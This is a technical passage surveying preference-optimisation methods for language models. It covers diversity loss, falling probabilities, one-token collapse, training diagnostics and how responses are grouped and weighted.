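Differences in reward cannot explain all of the lost diversity. At the KL-penalised optimum, two answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference model, but training can still favour one of them.

In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Every correctly formatted answer received the same reward of 1, and anything else received 0. The original model chose the name Astrid more than 10 percent of the time.

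They generated 10,000 answers from each model and divided the number of distinct values for each attribute by the number of valid answers. This measure tends to fall as the number of valid answers rises, because repeats become more common. To avoid this problem, the last column below converts the percentages back to approximate counts of distinct values, averaged over the three attributes.

| Model | Valid answers | Average diversity | Distinct values |
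|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.5% | 24.1% | 1,100 |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 99.3% | 20.4% | 2,000 |
| Online DPO | 100.0% | 8.5% | 850 |
| Online DivPO | 99.8% | 54.1% | 5,400 |

DPO on fixed pairs produced nearly twice as many distinct values as the original model, although its percentage of distinct values was lower. Online DPO did reduce diversity, since it produced fewer distinct values than the original model from more than twice as many valid answers. Online training can reinforce a loss of diversity because a less varied policy generates less varied training data.

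The remedy, Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), keeps DPO's loss but changes how pairs are chosen. It pairs the most unusual high-reward response, as preferred, with the most common low-reward response, as rejected. In the persona task, all valid answers had the same reward, so both responses in a pair could be valid, and training directly lowered the probability of common names. Lanchantin and colleagues added pairs of valid and invalid answers to preserve the format.

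Another DivPO experiment asked models for five keywords for a story with a given title and used a reward model to judge quality. One version of DivPO was 74.6 percent more diverse than DPO, but its reward was 6.4 percent lower. Relaxing the reward threshold increased diversity further but lowered quality. The method depends on a suitable measure of rarity. When a large language model judged which responses were most diverse, the number of distinct words rose by only 2 percent over the original model, compared with 35.1 percent when DivPO used the policy's own probabilities.

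*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows that GRPO can also concentrate a policy on one of several correct answers. With right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty, the objective depends only on the total probability of being right, so a policy that always gives the same correct solution scores as well as one that alternates among ten. GRPO gives every correct response in a group the same advantage, but common solutions appear in more groups and more often within each group, so training reinforces them more.

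In a test using a softmax policy over a small set of outputs, three of them correct, the correct output that started with the highest probability ended up with nearly all the probability. When the correct outputs started out equal, chance differences in sampling determined which one dominated. A rare correct output also has few opportunities to recover, because one with a probability of 1 percent appears in only about 8 percent of groups of eight.

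In the softmax policy, GRPO raises each correct output's logit, on average, in proportion to its probability. The differences in $e^{-\text{logit}}$ among the correct outputs therefore stay constant in expectation, just as the differences in $e^{-u}$ do under the set loss. GRPO favours the most probable correct output because it is sampled more often, whereas the set loss favours the highest-scoring positive even when each positive appears exactly once. The mean-margin loss preserves score gaps on fixed data, but with newly sampled responses it can amplify common answers as GRPO does.

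Lochab and colleagues' method, UCPO, adds a penalty for uneven probabilities among the correct answers. If $n$ sampled responses are correct, response $i$ receives the following share of their total advantage:

$$w_i=\frac{1-\tau}{n}+\tau\,\frac{1/\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\sum_{j}1/\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty, not a temperature, and the sum is over the correct responses. If one of two correct responses is three times as likely as the other and $\tau=0.5$, the less likely one gets 62.5 percent of the push. A set loss with $\beta=1$ and equal reference probabilities would give it 25 percent.

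Three models were trained on 10,000 competition problems and tested on five mathematics benchmarks. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single attempt, and Pass@64 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 64 attempts.

| Model | GRPO Pass@1 | UCPO Pass@1 | GRPO Pass@64 | UCPO Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
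| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 |

UCPO solved more problems in 64 attempts with all three models, though the smallest model's single-attempt accuracy fell by two points. The largest gain over GRPO on the DeepSeek 7B model, from 70 to 80 percent on AIME 2024, is a difference of three problems out of 30. An existing method that adds an entropy bonus to the advantages averaged 83.1 on that model, almost the same as UCPO.

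Pass@64 can rise because the model becomes more accurate on hard problems, even if its solutions are no more varied. Lochab and colleagues therefore also measured how many equations in each correct solution were absent from the other correct solutions to the same problem. The average was 0.182 for GRPO and 0.215 for UCPO. General entropy regularisation lowered it to 0.154, so more randomness overall did not make the correct solutions more varied.

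### Diversity under the set loss

No one appears to have directly measured diversity under a set loss. Gupta and colleagues report win rates and benchmark scores for MPO but no measure of variety. When they varied the sampling temperature, MPO's length-controlled win rate peaked at about 20.5 percent at temperature zero. At that temperature the model always gives its most likely continuation, so a high win rate doesn't measure how many other good answers it has learned.

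The default training setup of Leng and colleagues would make the drift harder to detect. Unless they state otherwise, they add an NLL term with a coefficient of 1 to every method. For a fixed group of positives, this term is lowest when the policy gives each the same probability, so it discourages the policy from making one positive much more likely than the others.

A direct test would be to train one policy with the set loss and another with the all-pairs loss, using the same groups and no NLL term. Sampling repeatedly from each policy would show how many different good answers it had learned, provided the policies were compared at equal accuracy.

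## Falling probabilities and collapsed output

Preference training can lower the probability of every preferred response in the data while ranking them further above the rejected ones. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and training lowers the preferred response's log-probability by 10 and the rejected one's by 50. The margin grows from 0 to 4 and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.018, but the preferred response is now 22,000 times less likely. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so neither the loss nor the margin reveals the fall.

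Some of the fall may be unavoidable, according to an argument summarised in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026). If developers first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses, those responses resemble samples from it. The average log-ratio of the policy to the reference model over such samples is minus a KL divergence, so it cannot be positive. In the earlier two-response example, the log-ratios of 0.380 and −0.620 average −0.12 under the reference model's even split. The argument does not limit the size of the fall or explain where the lost probability goes.

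### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain why the two responses tend to move together. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses' log-probabilities. A small gradient step on the DPO loss moves the parameters by $C(g_w-g_l)$, where $C$ is the learning rate times $\beta\sigma(-m)$. To first order, the log-probabilities change by

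$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\right),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\approx C\left(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\right).$$

The inner product $g_w\cdot g_l$ is large and positive when the parameter changes that raise one response also raise the other. The preferred response gains probability only if the inner product is below $\|g_w\|^2$, and the rejected one loses probability only if it is below $\|g_l\|^2$. The margin grows in either case, because the difference between the two changes is $C\|g_w-g_l\|^2$. Three examples, with changes in units of $C$, show the possible outcomes:

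| $\|g_w\|^2$ | $\|g_l\|^2$ | $g_w\cdot g_l$ | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 3 | +1.0 | −6.0 |
| 4 | 9 | 4.8 | −0.8 | −4.2 |
| 9 | 4 | 4.8 | +4.2 | +0.8 |

Yuan and colleagues often found a larger gradient for the rejected response than for the preferred one, which tends to make the log-probabilities of both fall. This is probably because a token's log-probability becomes more sensitive to the logits as the token becomes less likely, so lowering a response's probability enlarges its gradient. When the researchers trained models on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, both log-probabilities fell overall for Llama-3 8B but rose for Mistral 7B. A rise in both is a problem if training is meant to stop the model from writing the rejected response.

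The inner product tends to be large when the two responses share many tokens. Suppose they differ by one word in the middle. The gradients for the tokens before that word are identical and cancel. At the differing word, training raises the probability of the preferred token. The later tokens are the same in both responses, and training pushes their probabilities up after the preferred word and down after the rejected one. If the model assigns those tokens lower probability after the rejected word, the downward push is stronger and their probabilities fall in the preferred response too.

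Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The correct answer gained probability when the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative". It lost probability when they were "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment", and lost more when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement". These results support the shared-token explanation better than the exact condition. For the longer answers, the measured gradients still satisfied the condition for a rise, yet the correct answer's probability fell. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the first-order approximation. The condition also assumes plain gradient descent on one pair, whereas real training mixes many pairs in each batch.

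### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed large falls with single-token responses in *Unintentional Unalignment*, so shared tokens cannot be the whole explanation. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens and then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

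| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | variants of No, variants of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | variants of No, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | variants of Sure, Maybe, No, Never |

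Razin and colleagues call such a fall *likelihood displacement*. It is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, as in the third row, where the model changed only the spelling or spacing of "Yes". It is catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse responses, such as those with the opposite meaning. Training with IPO, or without the initial fine-tuning, gave similar results.

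This happens because of how the model computes its logits. It summarises the text so far in a vector, the hidden state, and multiplies it by a fixed-length vector for each token. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. In a one-dimensional example, the vectors for "Yes", "No" and "Never" could be 2, −1 and −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" then moves the hidden state in the positive direction, which raises the logit of "Yes" and lowers the other two. If the three tokens start with probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, moving the hidden state by 1 changes them to about 0.70, 0.30 and 0.01. The odds of "No" over "Never" improve from 17 to 46, but "Yes" is now the most likely token.

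Yuan and colleagues prove that the preferred token's probability must rise in their own single-token case, but they assume fixed hidden states, so the two results are compatible.

The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests through preference training. Its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, instead fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. When both responses in a pair are refusals, as with "No" and "Never", the difference between them may point towards compliance.

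To find the pairs responsible, they add up the hidden states at every position of each response. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ for the two sums, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2.$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall. The formula has the same form as the entanglement condition, with hidden states in place of gradients, and needs no backward pass. The score identified the harmful pairs in two standard datasets, where other similarity measures failed. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the loss of refusals and worked better than adding an NLL term.

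### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, focus on the part of the loss that pushes probabilities down. If a gradient step on the logits lowers one token's log-probability, every other token's logit rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of these tokens gains the most.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and a step of size 1 pushes down the last. The probabilities become 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.002. The top token gains 0.08, mostly from the two middle tokens, because the rejected token had only 0.01 to lose. If one of the middle tokens belonged to a good response, that response becomes less likely. Ren and Sutherland use this effect to explain why running DPO for too long on a fixed dataset makes even the desired outputs less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025)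 also links it to models that repeat themselves.

Pushing down a rejected response's probability does the most damage when the response is already very unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, finds that DPO's weight on these easy negatives often doesn't shrink enough.

However, DPO also pushes the preferred response up, which can cancel much of the squeezing. At the first position where the responses differ, they still share the same context. The combined step there raises the preferred token's logit, lowers the rejected token's by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged, so the preferred token's probability must rise if the logits are freely adjustable. Squeezing can occur at later positions, where the contexts differ and no preferred token offsets the downward push on the rejected one.

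Squeezing is a real local effect, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, warn against using a result about one downward step alone to predict where a whole DPO run will end. At successive checkpoints, they measured separately whether the upward and downward pushes moved the policy towards the responses that the finished model would generate. For prompts like those in the training data, most of the movement towards those responses came from the upward push, and the downward push had no clear effect. For prompts from another dataset, the downward push moved the policy away from the final responses early in training and towards them later.

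### Underdetermination and a repair

Those three accounts concern the path of training. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, instead locate the problem in the loss, which leaves the absolute probabilities undetermined. They split it into two parts. For a single pair, the split is

$$-\log\sigma(m)=-\frac m2+T(m),\qquad T(m)=-\tfrac12\log\sigma(m)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-m).$$

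The first part rewards a larger margin without limit. The second, $T$, is the loss for a tie and is lowest at a margin of zero. $T$ does not depend on which response won, so developers can apply it to unlabelled responses. If it covered every possible response, it would hold the policy near the reference model and fix the level of the scores. Standard DPO applies it only to the labelled pair, where it constrains only the difference between the two scores.

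Summing over all possible responses is impossible, so Guo and colleagues combine the unlabelled ones into a single "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses. Their pairwise method, PRO-P, adds a tie between each labelled response and the hyper response.

The two policies from the earlier example, (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) and (0.03, 0.01, 0.96), have the same DPO loss with a reference model of (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). With $\beta=1$, the loss terms for the ties with the hyper response are 0.71 and 0.75 for the first policy and 1.27 and 1.76 for the second, so the new loss is lower for the first.

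For long responses, the hyper response has a probability very close to 1 under both models, so its score is nearly zero. In practice, the repair therefore pulls each labelled response's score towards zero.

When Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on human dialogue comparisons at $\beta=0.1$, DPO's responses grew much longer and its win rate fell, while PRO-P kept both steady. They also trained a Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback, choosing the best $\beta$ for each method. PRO-P's length-controlled win rate was 20.2 percent against DPO's 18.4, and its IFEval score was 29.0 against 19.2. The smaller gap in win rate suggests that tuning $\beta$ avoids part of the problem.

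### Near-perfect ranking with one repeated token

In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) describe a model whose falling probabilities ended in the complete collapse of its output. Their data consisted of 5,383 driving situations, each with four responses ranked by the severity of their physical consequences. They trained Llama-2-7B with a Plackett–Luce ranking loss, using the average log-probability per token as the score and no reference model. On 600 unseen lists, the trained model ranked the best response first 99.5 percent of the time and ordered more than 94 percent of pairs correctly.

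Within 504 steps, or three passes over the data, 96 percent of the same policy's samples had degenerated, almost all into repetitions of "textt", a token that the original model hardly ever used. Li and colleagues measured how much probability training had moved away from the original model's predictions at each position in the rejected responses, and found that about 89 percent of it had gone to "textt".

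They repeated the training on 17 base-model lineages with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Fourteen collapsed within six times the original number of steps. Twelve of these settled on a single token, and the other two cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash". The other three lineages did not collapse, but the trainers stopped two of them at three times the original length. The third, Llama-3.2-3B, was trained for six times the original length and remained nearly as fluent as before. Training all the parameters, instead of a small adapter, also led to collapse.

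The cause was a shift in the final hidden state. Training moved this vector in nearly the same direction at every position, for every prompt and for both preferred and rejected responses. Li and colleagues call the average movement the *common-mode offset*. In four collapsing runs, adding the offset alone to the original model lowered the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses by 15 to 65 per token but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7, so the ranking loss did little to limit the offset.

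Four interventions show that the offset causes the collapse:

- Adding only the offset to the original model's hidden states made the repeated token the top choice at nearly every position of the rejected responses. Adding only the remaining, position-specific changes rarely did.
- Subtracting the offset from the rejected responses' hidden states before computing the loss prevented collapse in the Llama-2 run. The offset still grew, but it no longer pointed at one token.
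- Transplanting the offset into the untrained model made the token dominate on every held-out prompt. Random shifts of the same size did not. When the researchers removed only the part of the offset that favoured the token, the model collapsed onto a different one.
- Subtracting half of the offset's effect on the logits of a collapsed model reduced degenerate samples from 100 to 0 percent on 60 prompts. The model wrote normal text again, though not in the required answer format, which it had never learned.

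A token takes over only if the offset adds more to its logit than the lead held by the original model's top token. Li and colleagues call the first amount divided by the second the *dose*. In 510 training snapshots, no token took over most positions while the median dose was below 1. A dose above 1 does not always cause collapse, since Llama-3.2-3B reached 2.75 without collapsing.

This result differs from squeezing, which favours tokens that are already likely, because the tokens that took over usually started 17 to 39 logits below the most likely ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses also produced a shared offset, but it raised no token's logit by more than 3.4.

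### Standard DPO and SimPO

To compare losses, Li and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback pairs. They define a loss's *demand* as the gap in log-probability per token at which the gradient weight falls to about 1 percent of its starting value. For an averaged score, the demand is about $5/\beta$, or 42 at $\beta=0.12$. SimPO's demand is 2.4, including its required margin. DPO sums the log-ratios over all tokens, so for a 182-token response at $\beta=0.1$, its demand is $5/(0.1\times182)$, or about 0.3.

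The runs below start from the Llama-2-7B base model, except those marked SFT, which start from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. Length is relative to three passes over the data. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a reward model scores the trained model's sample higher than the starting model's.

| Loss | Length | Demand | Median dose | Degenerate samples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged score | 1× | 42 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
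| Averaged score with reference model | 3× | 42 | 4.53 | 99% | 17% |
| SimPO | 1× | 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters | 3× | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO, SFT | 1× | 3.0 | 0.15 | 1.3% | 63% |
| SimPO, SFT | 3× | 3.0 | 0.19 | 0% | 34% |
| DPO | 1× | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO | 3× | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

DPO did not cause collapse even after nine passes over the data. Li and colleagues attribute this to its low demand rather than its reference model, because adding a reference model to the averaged loss did not prevent collapse.

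Low demand is probably not the whole explanation. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.0003 raised DPO's demand to about 92, yet no DPO run reached a dose of 1. Summing the log-ratios must therefore also offer some protection. Conversely, an averaged loss with $\beta=10$ has a demand of only 0.5, yet its output deteriorated into unlikely text. That loss had no reference model, so a reference model may still protect against this deterioration.

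SimPO showed both kinds of collapse. When trained from the base model, it produced strings of unrelated words, which repetition counts missed but which received low reward-model scores on more than nine prompts in ten. Adding SimPO's offset alone to the base model did not reproduce this, so the offset was not the cause. Longer training of all the parameters caused one-token collapse on both Llama-2 and Llama-3.1.

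Starting from the SFT model with the official settings is a fairer test of SimPO as developers use it. No single token came to dominate the output, and the first run improved on the starting model. Tripling the length of the run raised held-out ranking accuracy from 67 to 75 percent, but the win rate fell from 63 to 34 percent.

### Ordering the rejected responses

The four-response ranking loss had one clear advantage over pairwise training. Li and colleagues tested whether each policy could order the three rejected responses in unseen driving lists, where guessing would get half the pairs right:

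| Training | Pairs of rejected responses in the right order |
|---|---|
| Best response against one other | 17–27% |
| Three responses, or all pairs | about 58% |
| Four-response ranking | 82–92% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 41.5% |

Pairwise training reversed the order more often than not. It compares the best response with only one other, so the loss doesn't require a bad response to score above a worse one. In the four-response loss, the second-best response loses one comparison, the third loses two and the last loses three, and training pushed the second-best down least and the last down most.

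The advantage did not depend on whether a run collapsed. It also did not appear on UltraFeedback, where pairwise training slightly improved the order of the rejected responses. A ranking loss may be worth its risks when it matters how bad a response is, as in driving, but the evidence comes from one dataset.

### Does an NLL term prevent collapse?

An NLL term directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred response, so the loss now rises if the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely. In the analysis by Yuan and colleagues, the term raises the limit on the inner product. For a pair with length-averaged scores, $\beta=2$ and a margin of zero, the preference loss pushes the preferred response up with strength 1, and an NLL term with a coefficient of 1 doubles this. The preferred response then becomes more likely as long as the inner product is below $2\|g_w\|^2$, instead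 of $\|g_w\|^2$. The limit loosens as the margin grows, because only the push from the preference loss fades.

Leng and colleagues tested the term on pairwise DPO and four group losses. The table shows average scores on 15 benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with $\beta=2$. The SFT model scored 39.0 before preference training. The first column uses the checkpoint that did best on mathematics during training, and the other two use the last checkpoint, at step 1,139.

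| Loss | Best checkpoint, no NLL | Last checkpoint, no NLL | Last checkpoint, with NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise DPO | 45.8 | 45.6 | 48.3 |
| Mean-margin | 42.2 | 2.1 | 47.8 |
| All-pairs | 45.7 | 11.3 | 52.0 |
| One-against-many | 46.1 | 8.8 | 50.0 |
| Set loss | 42.7 | 4.5 | 51.2 |

Without the NLL term, every group loss improved the model at first and then ruined it, while pairwise DPO stayed stable. The preferred responses' scores fell sharply under all four group losses, and adding the NLL term largely prevented this. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model showed the same pattern, except that pairwise DPO without the term also left the model worse than it started, down from 27.9 to 24.1. In online training on mathematics, the best checkpoints of runs with the term scored 0.7 to 3.2 points higher than those of runs without it.

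*ECHO* seems to contradict this. Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the driving lists for nine passes with several remedies. DPO-Positive adds a penalty when the preferred response's probability falls below the reference model's, and N-DPO keeps length-averaged log-probabilities close to the reference model's. Offset control combines the subtraction described above with a penalty on the offset's effect on the logits and, in this version, an NLL term.

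| Remedy | Share of lost probability going to the top token | Degenerate samples |
|---|---|---|
| NLL term | 71% | 2% |
| N-DPO | 78% | 18% |
| DPO-Positive | 81% | 24% |
| Offset control with NLL term | 20% | 6–12% |

The NLL term failed by the first measure but did better than any other remedy, including offset control, by the second. This is because the takeover moved to positions after the end of the answer, where the NLL term has no effect and someone reading the answers would not notice the takeover.

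The two studies also differ in almost every other respect:

| | Leng and colleagues | Li and colleagues, NLL run |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Pairwise and group losses on averaged log-ratios | Four-response ranking loss on averaged log-probabilities |
| $\beta$ | 2 to 15 | 0.12 to 0.40 |
| Demand per token | 0.3 to 2.5 | 13 to 42 |
| Starting model | SFT models; a base model for online training | Base model |
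| Training length | One pass, 1,139 steps | Nine passes, 1,512 steps |
| Evidence of collapse | Benchmark scores | Probabilities inside and after responses, and samples |

The results are therefore consistent. With moderate demand and one pass over the data, an NLL term kept the models useful. When the demand was at least five times as high and training was much longer, the term kept the visible answers intact, but one token still came to dominate elsewhere. The model family is unlikely to explain the difference, because an Olmo 3 7B base model with an NLL term also ended with more than 80 percent of the lost probability on one token after six times the usual training length.

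It is unclear whether the two studies observed the same kind of collapse. Leng and colleagues do not describe the text that their collapsed models produced, and Li and colleagues did not train with the mean-margin, one-against-many or set loss. Measuring the offset in the checkpoints trained without an NLL term would settle the question.

For ordinary quality, the NLL term appears to matter more than offset control. On UltraFeedback, Llama-2-7B won 64 percent of prompts against the base model with the NLL term alone and 65 percent with both the NLL term and offset control. With the subtraction and the penalty but no NLL term, it won 17 percent. Even with offset control, probability was still lost in other ways when training ran six times as long as usual. A further penalty prevented this on Olmo 3 but not on Olmo 2.

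Data filtering and PRO-P address other parts of the problem, and no study compares them directly with offset control. Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each response's gradient by the gradient's norm. To first order, the preferred response's probability then cannot fall, because the inner product of two unit vectors is at most 1. This would require computing a separate gradient for each response.

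### What to monitor

Held-out ranking accuracy can point in the wrong direction. Across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, Li and colleagues found a correlation of −0.78 between accuracy on unseen pairs and the win rate over the base model. Much of this reflects differences between losses, since the DPO runs had low accuracy and good samples while the SimPO runs had the reverse. But the SimPO runs from the SFT model show the same conflict with the loss held fixed. The following measurements cover what margin and accuracy miss:

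| Measurement | Problem it can detect | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses, tracked separately | Joint falls and joint rises | Gemma-2-9B's preferred responses became more likely, yet 11 of 12 saved samples cycled through forms of "crash" |
| Share of lost probability going to one token, including after the answer | A takeover that is not yet visible in samples | Misses groups of related words |
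| Repetition in samples | Loops | Misses strings of unrelated words |
| Log-probability of samples under the starting model | Strings of unrelated words | Repetitive text can look likely |
| Win rate according to a separate reward model | A general loss of quality | Depends on that model's own biases |
| Refusal rates and similar tests of behaviour | Probability moving to responses with the opposite meaning | Covers only the behaviours tested |
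| Size of the offset and the tokens it favours most | A coming takeover | Tested only on completed runs |

The last measurement gave the earliest warning. In seven of nine lineages, the token that took over was among the eight that the offset favoured most before the takeover, in one case 1,200 steps before. A fixed limit on the margin would not work as a substitute, because one-token takeover began at margins of 13 to 27 per token in Olmo 3 and 44 to 59 in Olmo 2.

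## Building the groups and computing the loss

A group loss treats every positive as good and every negative as bad, so what the policy learns depends on how the responses were sorted. To build the groups, developers need to collect several responses to each prompt and score them. For their fixed-dataset experiments, Leng and colleagues collected responses from 16 models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters and scored them with a reward model. The larger models probably produced most of the top responses and the smaller ones most of the bottom responses, so the two groups may differ in style as well as quality.

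In their online experiments, where the policy generated the responses, 16 GPUs handled generation while eight others trained the policy, so some responses may have come from a slightly older version of the policy. Gupta and colleagues trained models with MPO on a fixed dataset with four responses per prompt, which GPT-4 had rated from 0 to 10. They also trained on responses that the policy generated, in one case over three rounds with new responses each time.

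### Dividing the responses

The earlier group of eight responses, A to H, had ratings of 10, 8, 7, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Three common rules divide it as follows:

| Rule | Positives | Negatives | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom two | A, B | G, H | C, D, E, F |
| Top and bottom four | A, B, C, D | E, F, G, H | none |
| Above the mean, or not | A, B, C | D, E, F, G, H | none |

A small $k$ avoids having to label middling responses good or bad, but the model then learns nothing from them. If $k$ is half the number of responses, the two middle responses go into opposite groups even when their scores are nearly equal. Leng and colleagues discard a prompt if the scores at the boundary overlap, for example when the lowest-scoring positive response ties with the highest-scoring negative one. They ignore the scores after forming the groups.

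Splitting at the mean keeps every response, but the label on a middling response depends on the other ratings. With ratings of 8, 7, 7 and 2, the mean is 6 and both 7s are positives. If the last rating were also 7, the mean would be 7.25 and all three 7s would be negatives. MPO treats a response exactly at the mean, such as D, as a negative.

When responses are split at the mean rating, the positive group is empty only if all the ratings are equal. Gupta and colleagues suggest skipping such prompts. If one does reach their published code, the missing probability is replaced with $10^{-10}$, which gives the prompt a loss of about 23 but no gradient. This raises the reported loss without training the policy. *BEACON* (2025), which uses ordinary DPO, also skips a prompt for the round if a reward model gives all 16 of its responses the same score.

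An answer checker marks each response only as right or wrong, so a solution with one slip in the last line counts the same as nonsense. Ties among the right answers or among the wrong ones don't matter to losses that need only two sets, but a prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong offers no comparison. If the policy succeeds 5 percent of the time, 66 percent of groups of eight contain no right answer. If it succeeds 90 percent of the time, 43 percent contain no wrong one. The set loss is zero for an all-right group and undefined for an all-wrong group. An NLL term can still train the policy on an all-right group, but only by imitation.

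Rules based on relative ratings have the opposite problem, because they produce positives and negatives in almost any group. If all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, a top-and-bottom rule still labels some of them positive, and an NLL term then trains the policy to imitate them. If all eight are good, the rule still labels some of them negative. Developers could guard against both errors by also requiring a minimum score for positives and a maximum score for negatives.

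Middling responses can also be useful in pairwise training. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) selects the responses with the highest and lowest rewards, along with those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. These seven positions give 21 kinds of pair, and the paper trains a separate DPO policy on each kind. The method needs many samples per prompt. In the group of eight above, the seven positions correspond to only five different responses: A, B, D, G and H.

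### Weighting responses by their ratings

W-MPO adds $\alpha_w\,|r_i-\bar r|$ to each response's score in the set loss, where $r_i$ is the response's rating and $\bar r$ is the mean rating for the prompt. This multiplies the response's term in the sum of exponentials by $e^{\alpha_w|r_i-\bar r|}$.

Suppose four responses have ratings of 9, 7, 5 and 3 (mean 6), the policy's scores are all zero, and $\alpha_w=0.5$. The weights are then 4.48 for the responses rated 9 and 3, and 1.65 for the other two. The last column of the table uses the signed deviation, $r_i-\bar r$, instead of the absolute one.

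| Rating | Push without weights | Absolute deviation | Signed deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | up 0.250 | up 0.366 | up 0.087 |
| 7 | up 0.250 | up 0.134 | up 0.032 |
| 5 | down 0.250 | down 0.134 | down 0.087 |
| 3 | down 0.250 | down 0.366 | down 0.032 |

The signed version, from an appendix to the MPO paper, reverses the intended effect on the negatives. It also reduces the total push in each direction from 0.5 to 0.119, because adding to the positives' scores and subtracting from the negatives' makes the policy appear to rank the responses well already.

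With one positive and one negative response, both ratings are equally far from the mean, so absolute deviations cancel and leave ordinary DPO. Signed deviations instead add $\alpha_w$ times the rating gap to the margin, which weakens the gradient on the clearest pairs. ODPO has the opposite effect because it subtracts an offset that grows with the gap. W-MPO implementations should therefore use absolute deviations, as the paper's main text and published code do.

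### Choosing a subset of the responses

A policy can easily write more responses than developers can afford to train on. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *AMPO*, had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write 32 responses to each prompt. They kept the highest-rated response as the only positive and chose $k$ negatives from the other 31. They compared three ways of choosing:

- **Bottom-k** takes the $k$ lowest-rated responses.
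- **Coreset** converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It sorts the embeddings into $k$ clusters and takes the lowest-rated response from each.
- **Opt-Select** looks for a set of negatives, $S$, that lies close to as many low-rated responses as possible. It minimises

$$\sum_i e^{\bar r-r_i}\,\min_{j\in S} d_{ij},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two embeddings and ratings run from 0 to 1.

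Suppose the candidates include several near-identical refusals rated 0.1 and several confident factual errors rated 0.3. With $k=2$, Bottom-k may choose two refusals, so the loss never directly lowers the probability of the errors. Choosing responses from separate clusters can cover both kinds of failure.

Spreading the negatives out risks using good answers as negatives, because a cluster made up entirely of good answers also supplies one. This can happen with Opt-Select too. The best possible response has at least 37 percent of the weight of the worst, so a large cluster of good answers can outweigh a small cluster of bad ones. For example, a group might contain ten nearly identical answers rated 0.9 and three nearly identical answers rated 0.1, with $k=1$. If each bad answer has a weight of 1, the good answers weigh 4.5 in total and the bad ones 3. The objective that Opt-Select minimizes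 is then lower if the negative comes from the good cluster.

The AMPO paper includes a theorem that Opt-Select's choice of negatives maximises the expected reward. The theorem assumes that reducing one response's probability to zero also limits the probability of similar responses. But this limit doesn't apply to the highest-rated response, so a policy can put all its probability on that response whichever negatives the developer picks. Every choice then allows the same maximum reward, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer Opt-Select.

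The rules performed similarly, with length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 within 1.6 points of one another, about one standard error for a model of this kind. AMPO chooses bad answers as negatives, but its loss uses signed deviations, which give the worst of them less weight than they would otherwise have.

### Why a joint pass needs so much memory

Choosing fewer responses is one way to reduce the cost of a group loss. Another is to change how the computer calculates the gradient.

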